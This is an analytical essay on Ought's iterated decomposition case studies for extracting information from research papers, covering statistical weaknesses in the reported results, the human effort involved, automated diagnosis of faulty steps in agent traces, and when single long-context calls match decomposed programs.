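For adherence, Reppert and colleagues give p = 0.006 for the rise from 53% to 70%. They point out that this is too favourable, because they counted all 135 answers as independent. A program will probably get all of a trial's arms right if the paper reports adherence clearly, and may get them all wrong if the information is buried, so three arms from the same trial may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

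A p-value of 0.006 means that the difference is about 2.75 times its standard error, the usual measure of random variation. If the true standard error is 1.4 times as large, p rises to 0.05. Miller calculated the ratio of the true standard error to the simple one for three benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. The ratio was 3.05 with about 16 questions per group, 1.88 with 10, and 1.10 with about 3. Ought's test set probably had between two and three arms per trial, so the last ratio is the best guide, and it would put p at about 0.01. In the worst case, where all the arms of a trial succeed or fail together, p would be about 0.09. Comparing the programs arm by arm would probably lower these p-values somewhat.

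The usual remedy is to treat each group as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which uses several paraphrases of each question, resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. A developer with several arms per paper can likewise resample whole papers. The same study cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations were 40–60% too small.

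### Comparing the program with a trivial answer

On adherence, the baseline did worse than a trivial program that always answers "not mentioned". The final program got 24 more answers right than the baseline, but only 16 more than the trivial program.

Other tests have the same weakness. τ-bench tests how AI agents handle customers' requests, some of them deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The problem is much smaller on the retail tasks, where doing nothing passes 5 of 115, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

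It helps to score the arms with and without adherence information separately. Reppert and colleagues didn't publish this breakdown, but their error counts allow an estimate:

| Correct answers | Always "not mentioned" | Baseline | Final program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 56 arms with information | 0 | 0 to 5 | about 28 |
| 79 arms without information | 79 | 66 to 71 | about 67 |
| All 135 arms | 79 (59%) | 71 (53%) | 95 (70%) |

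The estimate for the final program assumes that all ten answers that gave irrelevant information or addressed the wrong question were about arms with adherence information. This was true of the published examples. If some of the ten were about other arms, the program did better than estimated on the first row and worse on the second.

If both groups of arms in this breakdown count equally, the baseline's score falls to about 46%, and the trivial and final programs score about 50% and 67%. The final program's gain over the baseline is then about 21 points, more than the 17 in the headline result.

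The program was still unreliable for a user. On the same assumption, it gave an answer other than "not mentioned" for about 50 arms, and only about 28 of these answers were correct. It returned "not mentioned" for the other 85, and about 67 of those answers were correct.

For placebo classification, the final program did far better than always answering "no placebo". But it beat the keyword rules by only two trials, which could easily be chance.

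### Numbers that don't add up

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The discrepancies are probably ordinary mistakes or undocumented scoring choices, but a few affect how strong the evidence is.

The placebo results cover only 48 of the 61 trials in the 47 test papers. Reppert and colleagues may have left out trials without a clear gold standard answer, or scored only one trial for most papers. The 13 missing trials couldn't have put the baseline ahead of the final program. If the baseline had got all 13 right and the final program all 13 wrong, they would have tied at 47 correct out of 61.

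The counts of the baseline's adherence errors add up to 65 instead of 64, and they also don't fit the number of arms. Without the 6 false positives, 59 errors remain, but only 56 arms had any adherence information to get wrong. Some of the invented answers may have been about the other arms, and could equally have been counted as false positives. The table above therefore gives a range for the baseline.

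The scores for naming experiments matter more, because they fit 20 items better than the 50 that Reppert and colleagues list, though half marks for partly correct answers could also explain the scores. The rise from 40% to 70% would have a p-value of about 0.005 by Fisher's test with 50 items, but about 0.11 with 20, in which case it could plausibly be luck.

The scoring leaves some room for bias. Reppert and colleagues report strong agreement between human raters on the placebo task, and someone outside the team wrote most of the gold standard answers. But they don't mention hiding from the scorers which program wrote each answer. This matters most for adherence, where answers are hardest to judge.

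### Picking the best program on the test set

Reppert and colleagues scored the baseline and six new programs on the participant flow test set, then reported the best of the six as their result, so some of its lead will be luck. If six programs were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would beat their average by about 5 points on 135 questions. The published error analysis also covers the test papers, so those papers may have influenced the repairs.

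Comparing many programs also produces more false alarms. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 questions and compared every pair. At least one pair appeared significantly different in 19% of the simulations, although the usual threshold is meant to limit false alarms to 5%. When six real models were compared on 1,497 questions, five pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

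A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons. For six programs compared with the baseline, this raises the p-value for adherence from 0.006 to 0.036. If accounting for related arms had already raised it to 0.01, the corrected value would be about 0.06 or 0.07.

Luck is still a poor explanation for the whole result. The winning program beat the runner-up on adherence by 9 points, and it also came first on experiments and arms. Ought's strongest result is on QASPER, where the developers tried programs they had already developed on medical papers and the same one came first again. The rise from 38% to 69% on 100 questions has a 95% interval of about 17 to 43 points.

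The smaller gains are less certain. Demonstrations raised the QASPER score from 55% to 69%, which Reppert and colleagues call significant. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06, though a question-by-question comparison might well give a lower one. Reppert and colleagues also report only one score for each program. Repeated runs would help because, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for analysing model evaluations, the same model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

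A cleaner design uses one set of questions to choose the program and another to report its score. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of how much a model gains from better code around it, chooses the improved code by its performance on validation questions. It then runs both the original and the chosen version several times on a separate test set.

### Better selection, demonstrations or decomposition?

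On both adherence and QASPER, roughly half of the gain came with the new selection method and half with demonstrations. But Ought tested demonstrations for generation only together with the new selection method, so this split depends on the order in which the changes were added. Demonstrations might have helped the original baseline less, because a model can't match an expert's level of detail when the paragraph it is given doesn't contain the answer. Ought would have needed to test one more program, with the old selection method and demonstrations, to find out.

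*Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) includes a full comparison of this kind. The researchers ran two systems with each of two models, and five raters scored the twelve randomly labelled outputs without knowing which combination produced each one. Twelve outputs are too few for firm conclusions, but the design separates the effect of the system from that of the model.

The new selection method replaced a small ranking model with text-davinci-002 and also let the program answer from several paragraphs instead of one. Reppert and colleagues found that reading several paragraphs mostly fixed answers that had wrongly been "not mentioned". Keeping the old ranker's top five paragraphs might therefore have achieved part of the gain, but they don't report a score for that.

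The best program for participant flow and QASPER has the same two steps as the baseline, so its gains did not come from splitting the task further. Pruning and decontextualization, the repairs that did add a step, had mixed results.

Whether adding demonstrations counts as decomposition depends partly on the definition. Reppert and colleagues use "iterated decomposition" for the whole process of finding a weak step and improving it by any of several means. Adding demonstrations clearly counts in this sense, and having separate steps made it easier to see that generation needed them. But a developer can also add demonstrations to a single prompt, so the gain from them is evidence for inspecting and repairing a program, and hardly any evidence that a program with more steps will do better.

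Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* for programs in which several models discuss a problem. Discussion did better than a single model only when the prompt had no demonstrations. With a strong prompt, a single model did almost as well as the best discussion method. Ought's closest equivalent to a single model was a prompt filled with as much of the paper being analysed as would fit. That prompt had no demonstrations, and Reppert and colleagues report scores for it only on the placebo task.

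More recent work also suggests that expert examples can matter a great deal. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts with a handwritten program and improves it automatically, partly by using records of what an expert did. On a set of tasks called Telecom, the original program scored 68.4%. It scored 75.4% after an AI model revised it using only its results, and 94.4% with the full method. On another set, Retail, the scores were 72.8%, 77.2% and 82.5%. The version without expert records also lacked the building blocks made from them, and a different model revised it, so the records may not explain the entire difference.

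### Did reading the traces help?

Ought's developers read execution traces and their programs improved, but the programs might also have improved if the developers had spent the same time looking only at papers, answers and scores. Reppert and colleagues didn't test this. Doing so would have required a second group of developers with the same models and deadline but no access to the traces.

*Meta-Harness* (2026) makes this comparison with a coding agent in place of the human developer. The agent repeatedly rewrote a program for classifying text. The table shows the accuracy of the programs it proposed.

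| What the agent could read | Median | Best |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full execution traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The full traces helped a lot, but the summaries hardly helped, possibly because they left out the details that would have revealed the fault. This supports Ought's idea that inspecting a program's steps helps in repairing it. But an agent can read far more text than a person, so the benefit for human developers could be smaller.

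No independent team appears to have published a replication of Ought's case studies. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 563 people have bookmarked ICE and there are 70 copies of its code, which indicates interest in the tool but is little evidence about the method. A developer, omarmung, rewrote the library in another programming language as *icejs* but did not evaluate the method. A team attempting a replication would have to use a current model instead of text-davinci-002, and could start with QASPER because its questions and answers are public.

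### A checklist for judging a refined program

Problems like these are common. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found weaknesses in how all ten reported results. For a program that someone has repeatedly repaired, these checks cover the main risks:

- **Sample size:** Convert the percentages back into counts and calculate Wilson intervals. By Miller's formula, if two versions disagree on 30% of questions, it takes about 230 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain.
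- **Pairing and groups:** Compare the versions case by case, and keep answers from the same paper together.
- **Trivial programs:** Score a program that always gives the most common answer, and one that only searches for keywords.
- **Types of error:** Report accuracy separately for cases where the paper contains the answer and cases where it doesn't.
- **Fresh papers:** Count how many versions competed, and score the winner on papers that played no part in choosing it.
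- **Cause:** Remove one repair at a time, and try the same examples in a simpler program.
- **Scoring:** Hide from the scorers which version wrote each answer.

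## How much human work it takes, and how much models can take over

A developer who follows this checklist needs more papers, more correct answers and more scoring, all of which take people's time. Reppert and colleagues don't report how many hours their case studies took or how many times they repeated the loop. Ought's outline of the September 2022 meeting where it demonstrated the placebo program doesn't give these figures either. But the descriptions of the work show which parts a developer has to do again for every new question and which parts only need to be done once.

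### Where the work went

Making the answer key took the most people. Two Surge workers and a reviewer at Ought each had to find the answers in every paper, so the 47 papers in the placebo test set took about 141 readings. The development papers also needed correct answers.

Designing the placebo program took a different kind of work. Someone had to read trials, notice their own steps in reaching an answer, turn those steps into code and debug it. Andreas Stuhlmüller ran the placebo case study, and Justin Reppert and Charlie George ran the other two. Other colleagues chose the tasks and worked on ICE.

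The repairs differ a lot in how much work they add for each new question:

| Repair | What a person has to do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Special program, as for placebos | Study how experts read, then design and debug the steps | For every question |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Label examples, for at most a few hours | For every question |
| Prompt in the style of a textbook or forum | Write worked examples with explanations | For every subtask |
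| "Not mentioned" score | Choose a threshold | Once for all questions |
| Demonstrations | Answer the question and mark the supporting passage | For every question, but the answer key can already contain this |

The few hours for fine-tuning were a limit that Ought set itself, not a measurement.

Scoring also takes a lot of work. Reppert and colleagues compared seven programs on 135 adherence answers and four programs on 100 QASPER questions, a total of 1,345 answers to check against the key. That total covers only the published comparisons on two tasks and excludes the versions the developers tried along the way.

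### A simple cost model

Suppose a developer wants to answer n different questions about papers. Each question needs an answer key, which takes K hours. The developer can write a special program for each question, at B hours apiece, or spend F hours on one shared program and then S hours adapting and testing it for each question. The total hours are

special programs: n × (K + B)

shared program: F + n × (K + S)

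The shared program takes less time once n is larger than F / (B − S).

These figures are invented, because Ought didn't publish real ones. If a key covers 40 papers and three people spend 15 minutes each on every paper, K is 30 hours. In this example, a special program takes 60 hours, the shared program 150 hours, and each adaptation 4 hours.

| Number of questions | Special programs | Shared program | Answer keys (included in both) |
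|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90 hours | 184 hours | 30 hours |
| 3 | 270 hours | 252 hours | 90 hours |
| 20 | 1,800 hours | 830 hours | 600 hours |

With these figures, the shared program saves time overall from the third question on. If it took 300 hours to develop instead of 150, it would save time from the sixth. Elicit had about 20 preset questions, so Ought had good reason to look for repairs that work across questions, even if the real hours were quite different.

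The last column shows that with 20 questions and a shared program, the answer keys take 600 of the 830 hours. Once a developer stops writing special programs, most of the remaining work is finding the correct answers.

Moving to a new field can take little human work when someone else has already provided the answers and supporting passages. The QASPER dataset came with both, and Ought reused the participant flow program without redesigning it. The developers still had to clean up the data a little, run the programs and score the answers.

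Elicit's users could also type their own questions, and nobody can write an answer key for each of those. Answering them takes almost no extra human work, but nobody knows how accurate the answers are. The 69% on QASPER is probably the best guide to what users could have expected from Ought's best program, because most QASPER questions were also specific to one paper. It is a rough guide, since Elicit's users worked in many other fields.

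A shared program can also do worse than one written for a single question. On placebos, the "not mentioned" score did slightly worse than the ranker it was supposed to replace, while the special program did far better than both. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) found a similar benefit from customization when language models extracted data for meta-analyses. The models rarely extracted wrong information but often left out important information, and customized prompts raised recall by up to 15%. Work on a single question can therefore be worthwhile if many people ask it or if mistakes would have serious consequences. It doesn't have to take 60 hours. The keyword rules for placebos were also a special program, and a developer could write something like them in an afternoon.

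### Running the program

For a paper with 80 paragraphs, the final placebo program also needs roughly 400 model calls to answer one question. The shared program needs 81, one for each paragraph and one to write the answer. For 20 questions, the shared program would need 1,620 calls per paper, or 162,000 for a literature review of 100 papers.

In 2022, each of these was a call to a large model. Services that answer yes-or-no questions can now do the selection cheaply. At the price Deußer and colleagues paid for Jev, 162,000 requests would cost less than $5, though long paragraphs could raise the cost. An hour of an expert's time costs many times more, so a developer today should usually be willing to make extra calls to save human work.

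### How many rounds a prompt takes

The best independent evidence on effort comes from researchers who used Elicit but did not build it. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) tried to get Elicit to extract the same information that people had extracted for seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences. For each review, one researcher wrote prompts and revised them using eight papers, for at most five rounds per prompt. A prompt passed if Elicit gave the right answer for at least seven of the eight papers. The researcher then tested the passing prompts on eight new papers.

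The researcher had to try 90 variables (such as the study species or whether the authors declared conflicts of interest) to get 70 that passed (78%). On the new papers, only 48 of those 70 (69%) passed again, just over half of the original 90.

Lagisz and colleagues counted rounds, not hours:

| Outcome in development | Variables | Rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed in the first round | 30 | 30 |
| Passed in the second round | 28 | 56 |
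| Passed in the third or fourth round | 12 | 45 |
| Failed after five rounds | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 231 |

Someone had to compare Elicit's answers with the correct ones in every round, about 1,850 comparisons in total. Failures accounted for 43% of the rounds.

Stopping after two rounds would have saved 81 of the 231 rounds and lost only 12 of the 70 successful prompts. So a developer choosing between a third attempt at one question and a first attempt at another should probably try the new one, unless the old one is particularly important.

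The drop on new papers probably came partly from the researcher fitting the prompts too closely to the first eight papers, but eight papers are also very few. Elicit's average accuracy on the new papers was about 86.6%. If every prompt had this accuracy and mistakes were independent, about 71% of prompts would pass by getting at least seven out of eight right, close to the 69% that did. A prompt that is right only 70% of the time would still pass about one test in four. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is good, though prompts that did better in development did tend to do better in the test. Using more papers might have been more useful than doing extra rounds of development.

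The study also shows that a prompt that works in one field may not work for the same question in a neighbouring field. The researcher used 13 variables in more than one review, each with the same initial prompt. The prompts for four of them, including whether the authors had registered a protocol, succeeded in all seven reviews. But the prompt about data availability succeeded in only two of six reviews, and the one about funding in only one of six, though both questions sound easy.

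Part of the difficulty was that the people who had done the original reviews often gave vague descriptions of what to extract, and the researcher had to put considerable effort into making them precise. Human colleagues can fill in the gaps from experience or by asking. A developer can't avoid this work by choosing a better program, since somebody has to decide what the question means.

An estimate of the human work should also include upkeep. In May 2025, before Lagisz and colleagues had analysed their data, Elicit changed its default settings to a "high accuracy" mode. They ran the same prompts on the same papers again. Only 77% of the answers exactly matched the earlier ones, and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.053), but the upgrade didn't clearly improve accuracy. A developer who changes the model in a finished program has to score the program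 again on every question that matters.

(Lagisz and colleagues received temporary free access to Elicit for some of their tests, but say that the company took no part in designing the study.)

None of this directly tests iterated decomposition. Lagisz and colleagues could revise their prompts and read the quotations and reasons that Elicit displayed, but they couldn't open the intermediate calls or change the program. With a full trace, the researcher might have fixed some of the 20 failures or given up on them sooner.

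### What Ought expected automation to need

Reppert and colleagues expected language models to take over most or all of this loop eventually. The models would write the decompositions, analyse the errors and change the programs. The researchers listed six things that had to happen first, and most of them have at least partly happened:

1. **Faster iteration.** Ought expected a period in which human programmers could make many rounds of changes a day. Coding agents have made this realistic. They already write a large fraction of production code, according to Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*.
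2. **More complex decompositions.** Ought considered its own programs fairly simple, even with hundreds of calls. Some of the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied took up to 200 steps, each depending on earlier ones. But these agents mostly chose their own steps, so there was no developer's plan to check them against.
3. **Better debugging tools.** Developers needed a faster way to get from a wrong answer to its cause and then to a possible repair. Besides viewers for people, there are now tools that try to name the faulty step themselves. *CatchBench* (2026) describes several, including a debugging toolkit called AgentDebugX.
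4. **Tools that models can use.** A model can only learn to diagnose programs if it has access to the traces. This is no longer much of an obstacle, because coding agents can read traces as ordinary files. Whether they draw the right conclusions is another matter.
5. **Debugging during a run.** Ought wanted programs that could change their own decomposition in the middle of a task. Agents can do this in principle, but they are bad at noticing when they should. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, agents still solved the task after only 30.5% of first mistakes, and they never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of cases.
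6. **Lower running costs.** Ought suggested training cheaper models to imitate expensive decompositions. Small models can now do some of the individual jobs well, including selecting text and checking an agent's steps.

The weakest point is diagnosis. A model that blames the wrong step will repair something that wasn't broken.

### Can a model find the faulty step?

Rahman and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far. They collected records of agents fixing software, operating a computer through a terminal and analysing biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then tested whether six models could find the same step from the records.

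| Type of task | Average steps per run | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software engineering | 28 | 26.8% |
| Computer use | 33 | 32.3% |
| Biological data analysis | 10 | 63.2% |

The six models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may already be too low. Still, size didn't seem to help much within this group, and no model was best at everything.

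An approximate location can help a person find a mistake. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in only 21.9% of the software runs, but it came within three steps in 48.7%. A developer who relies on it to narrow the search reads seven steps instead of 28, and the mistake is among them about half the time. A program that makes repairs automatically benefits less, because it needs an exact location to make a specific change.

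One reason for the difficulty is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. In the software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step, but 40.4% after a wrong one. By the end, a run can contain many bad steps that are only consequences of the first. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

Earlier tests found the same problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and compared three ways of looking for it:

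- Give the model the whole record and ask for the faulty step.
- Show it the record one step at a time, and stop when it reports a mistake.
- Ask which half of the record contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on.

The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. *DeFA* (2026) later tested the one-step-at-a-time method on the same 184 failures with three different models, as a comparison for a new method. The one-step-at-a-time method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%.

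People also find this hard. Zhang and colleagues report that three experts spent 84.3 hours on the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, including time spent checking each other's work. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. At that rate, it would take about 29 hours to go through the 64 adherence errors of Ought's baseline. The actual time was probably shorter, because Ought's program had only two steps to choose from.

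Many traces also contain more than one fault. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people mark every error in 148 traces. The annotators found 841, an average of nearly six per trace. The best model scored only 11% when it had to give both the location and the type of each error. Some traces were too long to fit in the models' context windows.

### Training a model to diagnose

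General-purpose models may be bad at locating mistakes partly because nobody has trained them to do it. Rahman and colleagues trained a model called Scout on 1,904 runs in which every step was already labeled correct or incorrect. Scout has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), making it much smaller than the six models in their main test. They report that Scout located mistakes far better than much larger models, and that this advantage carried over to the biological tasks, which it had not seen in training.

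The training had to deal with a problem much like the one with Ought's adherence scores. Most steps in a run are correct, so a checker can score well by approving everything. Let R₁ be the share of correct steps that the checker approves, and R₂ the share of mistakes that it catches. A checker that approves everything has R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0, so the average of the two is 0.5 even though it catches no mistakes. Rahman and colleagues instead rewarded Scout for the product R₁ × R₂, which is zero for a checker that approves everything and for one that rejects everything.

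The larger models had biases of this kind. On the software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 detected only 32% of the failures, so a developer who relied on it would miss most of the problems. GPT-5.5 detected 82%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged as failures were fine, so it would waste a lot of a developer's time on programs that worked.

Training needs labelled mistakes, which take a lot of work to produce. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that the labels are often ambiguous, because it can take considerable expertise to say which step was decisive. It takes less work to deliberately spoil one step of a good run, because nobody has to search for the mistake. *CatchBench* describes a collection of 12,326 runs made this way. However, planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than the ones programs make by themselves.

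*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) raises another possibility, that models already contain the information about which step failed but don't give it when prompted. If so, better prompts or better ways of reading out the answer could help identify the failed step without new labels.

Splitting up the diagnosis also seems to help. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a structured analysis that weighs competing explanations and separates causes from symptoms classified failures substantially better than a model that read the raw trace in one pass. So diagnosis may be a good task for a language model program.

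### Why Ought's programs should be easier to diagnose

Most of this evidence comes from agents, and a program like Ought's is much easier to diagnose. The developer wrote the steps, so the diagnosing model can be told in advance what each one is supposed to do. Many of the calls are also independent, so an error on paragraph 12 doesn't affect the output for paragraph 13.

Part of the diagnosis doesn't need a model. If the answer key marks the supporting passages, a few lines of code can check whether the selection step picked them. Code can also run the oracle test on every failure by supplying the marked passages. This would have shown Ought which of the 51 false negatives needed only better selection and which needed a second repair.

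The test is stronger evidence than a model's opinion because it shows what happens when the suspect step is changed. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to define a decisive error, but changing step 5 of an agent's run can alter everything that follows, while a change in a two-step program alters only the answer.

So a developer who wants to automate the loop has a reason to keep the program simple and its steps separate. The figures for short runs also support this, though those tasks differed from the others in more than length.

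### Judging research without a key

Ought's loop also needs someone to notice when an answer is wrong. If there is an answer key, a model only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but otherwise it has to judge the research itself.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested this on research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The researchers had a language model insert one specific error, such as an unsupported claim, into each of several hundred existing reasoning steps, searches and reports. Two people checked all 472 pairs of original and damaged versions. A judge passed if it scored the original higher than the damaged version. The table shows the best result among 14 judges for each type of error.

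| Where the error was | Best judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---:|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools, such as searches | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

The scores for reasoning and final reports are below the 50% expected from guessing, but a tie counted as a failure. A judge that gave both versions 8 out of 10 therefore failed, even though it hadn't rated the bad one higher. Ties are probably why one model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0% on reasoning errors. A judge that gives both versions the same score still doesn't help a developer find faults.

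The judges did better when they assessed individual steps or passages than when they scored a whole run or report at once, which supports Ought's preference for small steps that someone can check separately. They were especially bad at checking evidence, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to run the loop on questions without known answers.

### Letting a model make the repair

Once a developer has an answer key, models can already do much of the repair. In *Meta-Harness*, a coding agent with access to full traces proposed much better programs than one given only scores. Optimizers given only a final score can still improve a program, but the score doesn't show which step to change.

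The full method in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used records of what an expert had done as well as results, and it did better than revision based on results alone. A coding agent should probably get the traces, the papers and the expert's answers with their supporting passages, as Ought's developers did.

An agent also needs strict rules about when to keep a change. Ought's pruning step improved the answers about experiments but made the answers about arms worse, so an agent that checked only the answers about experiments would have kept it. A sensible rule would be to test each change on all the questions and keep the new version only if it does better on papers the agent can't read.

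Sometimes it is easier to run a program several times and choose the best attempt than to repair it. Rahman and colleagues took existing records of agents that had attempted the same task several times, and used Scout to pick the most promising attempt. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8% of the time, and picking among attempts raised this to 90.2%. On a set of software tasks, the success rate rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. This method doesn't change the program, so the same faults will turn up in the next task, and every task needs several runs.

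### The work that is left

If models could do all the designing, debugging and adapting, the shared program in the invented example with 20 questions would need 600 hours of human work instead of 830, and special programs would need 600 instead of 1,800. The shared program would lose its main advantage, and a developer could have a program made for each question whenever this gave better answers.

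The answer keys would still take 600 hours, and might well take more. An agent can try hundreds of versions overnight, and the more versions it tests on the same papers, the more likely the best score is due to luck. Lagisz and colleagues put each prompt through at most five rounds, and nearly a third fell below the threshold on new papers. If automated repair required twice as many papers with known answers, the keys in the example would take 1,200 hours, more than the shared program originally took in total.

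Models can also help make the answer keys. Lagisz and colleagues recommend using Elicit as a second reader alongside a person, with another person to settle disagreements. This would fit easily into Ought's arrangement, where two workers answered separately and a third person decided. Replacing one of the two workers with a model would cut the example's 600 hours to 400.

Models aren't yet as reliable as the people they would replace. When two people independently extracted 208 answers, they disagreed on 4, while Elicit differed from the agreed answers on 22. But Elicit also helped uncover 8 mistakes in the human data across the whole study. A second reader that makes more mistakes than the first is still useful if its mistakes are different.

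The model that helps write the answer key should be different from the one inside the program. If both misread a sentence in the same way, the program's wrong answer will match the key and be counted as correct. The person should also answer before seeing the model's answer, because it is easy to agree with a plausible one.

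## When written-out steps are still worth having

Someone who wants to extract information from research papers today has three main options:

- Put the whole paper and the question into one call to a strong model.
- Give an agent tools, such as search, and let it choose its own steps.
- Write the steps in advance, as Ought's developers did, and have a model carry out each one.

The best choice depends on how accurate the answers are, how much they cost and how easily a person can check them. All three options need an answer key, because without one nobody can tell how accurate even a single call is.

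### When the whole paper fits

Reppert and colleagues say that most of their decompositions helped by making better use of papers that were too long for one prompt. That reason mostly no longer applies. The version of GPT-5.4 in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) could take a million tokens, about 240 times text-davinci-002's limit. Nearly every QASPER paper fits into 16,000 tokens, so about 60 of them would fit in one prompt.

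*ChunkRank* (2026) directly tests whether splitting still helps. One program cut each document into pieces, ran the question on each piece separately and kept the first answer it got. The alternative was a single call to Claude Haiku 4.5 with the whole document. The two did about equally well on questions that need only one fact. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different places, the single call scored 55 points and the program scored 35.

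This result partly reflects how the program worked. The HotpotQA documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens, and the researchers deliberately cut them into pieces of up to 256 tokens, which often separated facts that belonged together. Ought's baseline had the same fault, but its best program for QASPER gave all the selected paragraphs to the final call, which could combine them. The HotpotQA result is therefore a reason not to answer from isolated pieces, but it doesn't show that selecting text is harmful.

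But selection may not improve scores. *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (2025) tested a selection method with Llama-3-8B, a small model with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens. On QASPER, the model scored 44.8 without selection and 44.6 with it. On LooGLE, which has much longer documents, selection raised the score from 21 to 45.

*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) found that simply finding relevant passages and answering from them in one call could match or beat more complicated multi-stage programs. The tests used multiple-choice and short-answer questions about single documents, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for scientific or legal questions.

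### When there is too much to keep track of

A model can accept a long text and still use it badly. In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 72% on six long-input tests, with scores from 53% to 88%. Google has since released stronger models, and these scores don't show that splitting the text would have worked better, but they are a reason for builders to test a long prompt before relying on it.

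Language models are particularly weak at counting. A test called OOLONG-synth joins many small classification tasks into one long document and asks about the totals, much like asking how many of 500 customer reviews are negative. *Trained Agentic Context Management* reports that a model reading everything at once starts to do worse when the document is long enough, because it has too many items to track. A program can classify each item in a separate call and count the results accurately with ordinary code.

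Some collections are also too large for any current model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast episode with Elicit's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller described searching the literature on a friend's cancer. Even after filtering, about 5,000 papers remained. At 8,000 tokens each, they would total 40 million tokens, 40 times what GPT-5.4 could take. Stuhlmüller doubted that a model could reason coherently about that much evidence in a single prompt.

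### Extracting data from trials

The studies closest to Ought's own tasks are about clinical trials, and in these, extra steps still seem to help.

*EviSearch* (2026) used reports of trials in one type of prostate cancer. Clinicians had extracted 133 values from each report. One program extracted the values in large batches, with one call per batch. Another used the same model as an agent that searched the report for what it needed. The agent scored about three points higher, which removed about 30% of the remaining errors, and the gap was much larger than the difference between two runs of the same program. Another agent could ask questions about the PDF but had no search tool, and it gained less than one point, so how the program found its evidence mattered more than the fact that it took several steps.

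*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives a more dramatic example. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract a table of results for 12 patient subgroups from a lung cancer trial in one go. The model made at least one error in eight rows and left out two. A program that used the same model got the whole table right. It first defined the columns, then filled in the values, then corrected them against the paper. However, this is a single table that the researchers chose to illustrate what can go wrong.

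*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) compares ways to extract information from trial protocols, the documents that set out how researchers will run a trial. A program that retrieved relevant passages did better than models given only carefully written prompts, particularly on complicated topics such as side effects and treatments. The comparison used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model might narrow the gap.

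The table shows the main scores. The studies measured accuracy in different ways, so only the two numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | One call | Splitting, selecting or searching |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-fact questions, set 1 (*ChunkRank*) | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| One-fact questions, set 2 (*ChunkRank*) | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Combining facts, HotpotQA (*ChunkRank*) | 55.1 | 34.6 |
| QASPER papers, Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 44.6 |
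| Much longer documents, Llama-3-8B | 21.3 | 45.1 |
| Prostate cancer trials (*EviSearch*) | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| Trial protocols, GPT-4o | 62.6 | 69.6 |

*ChunkRank* used only 100 questions for each of the first two rows, so those small differences mean little.

More steps can also make the output less predictable. *TimeTox* (2026) uses the schedule of visits and tests in a cancer trial's protocol to measure how much of patients' time the trial takes up. It compared a single pass with a program that first reconstructed the schedule and then counted, and found a trade-off between accuracy on artificial protocols and stability on real ones. A builder who tested only on artificial protocols could therefore pick the wrong design.

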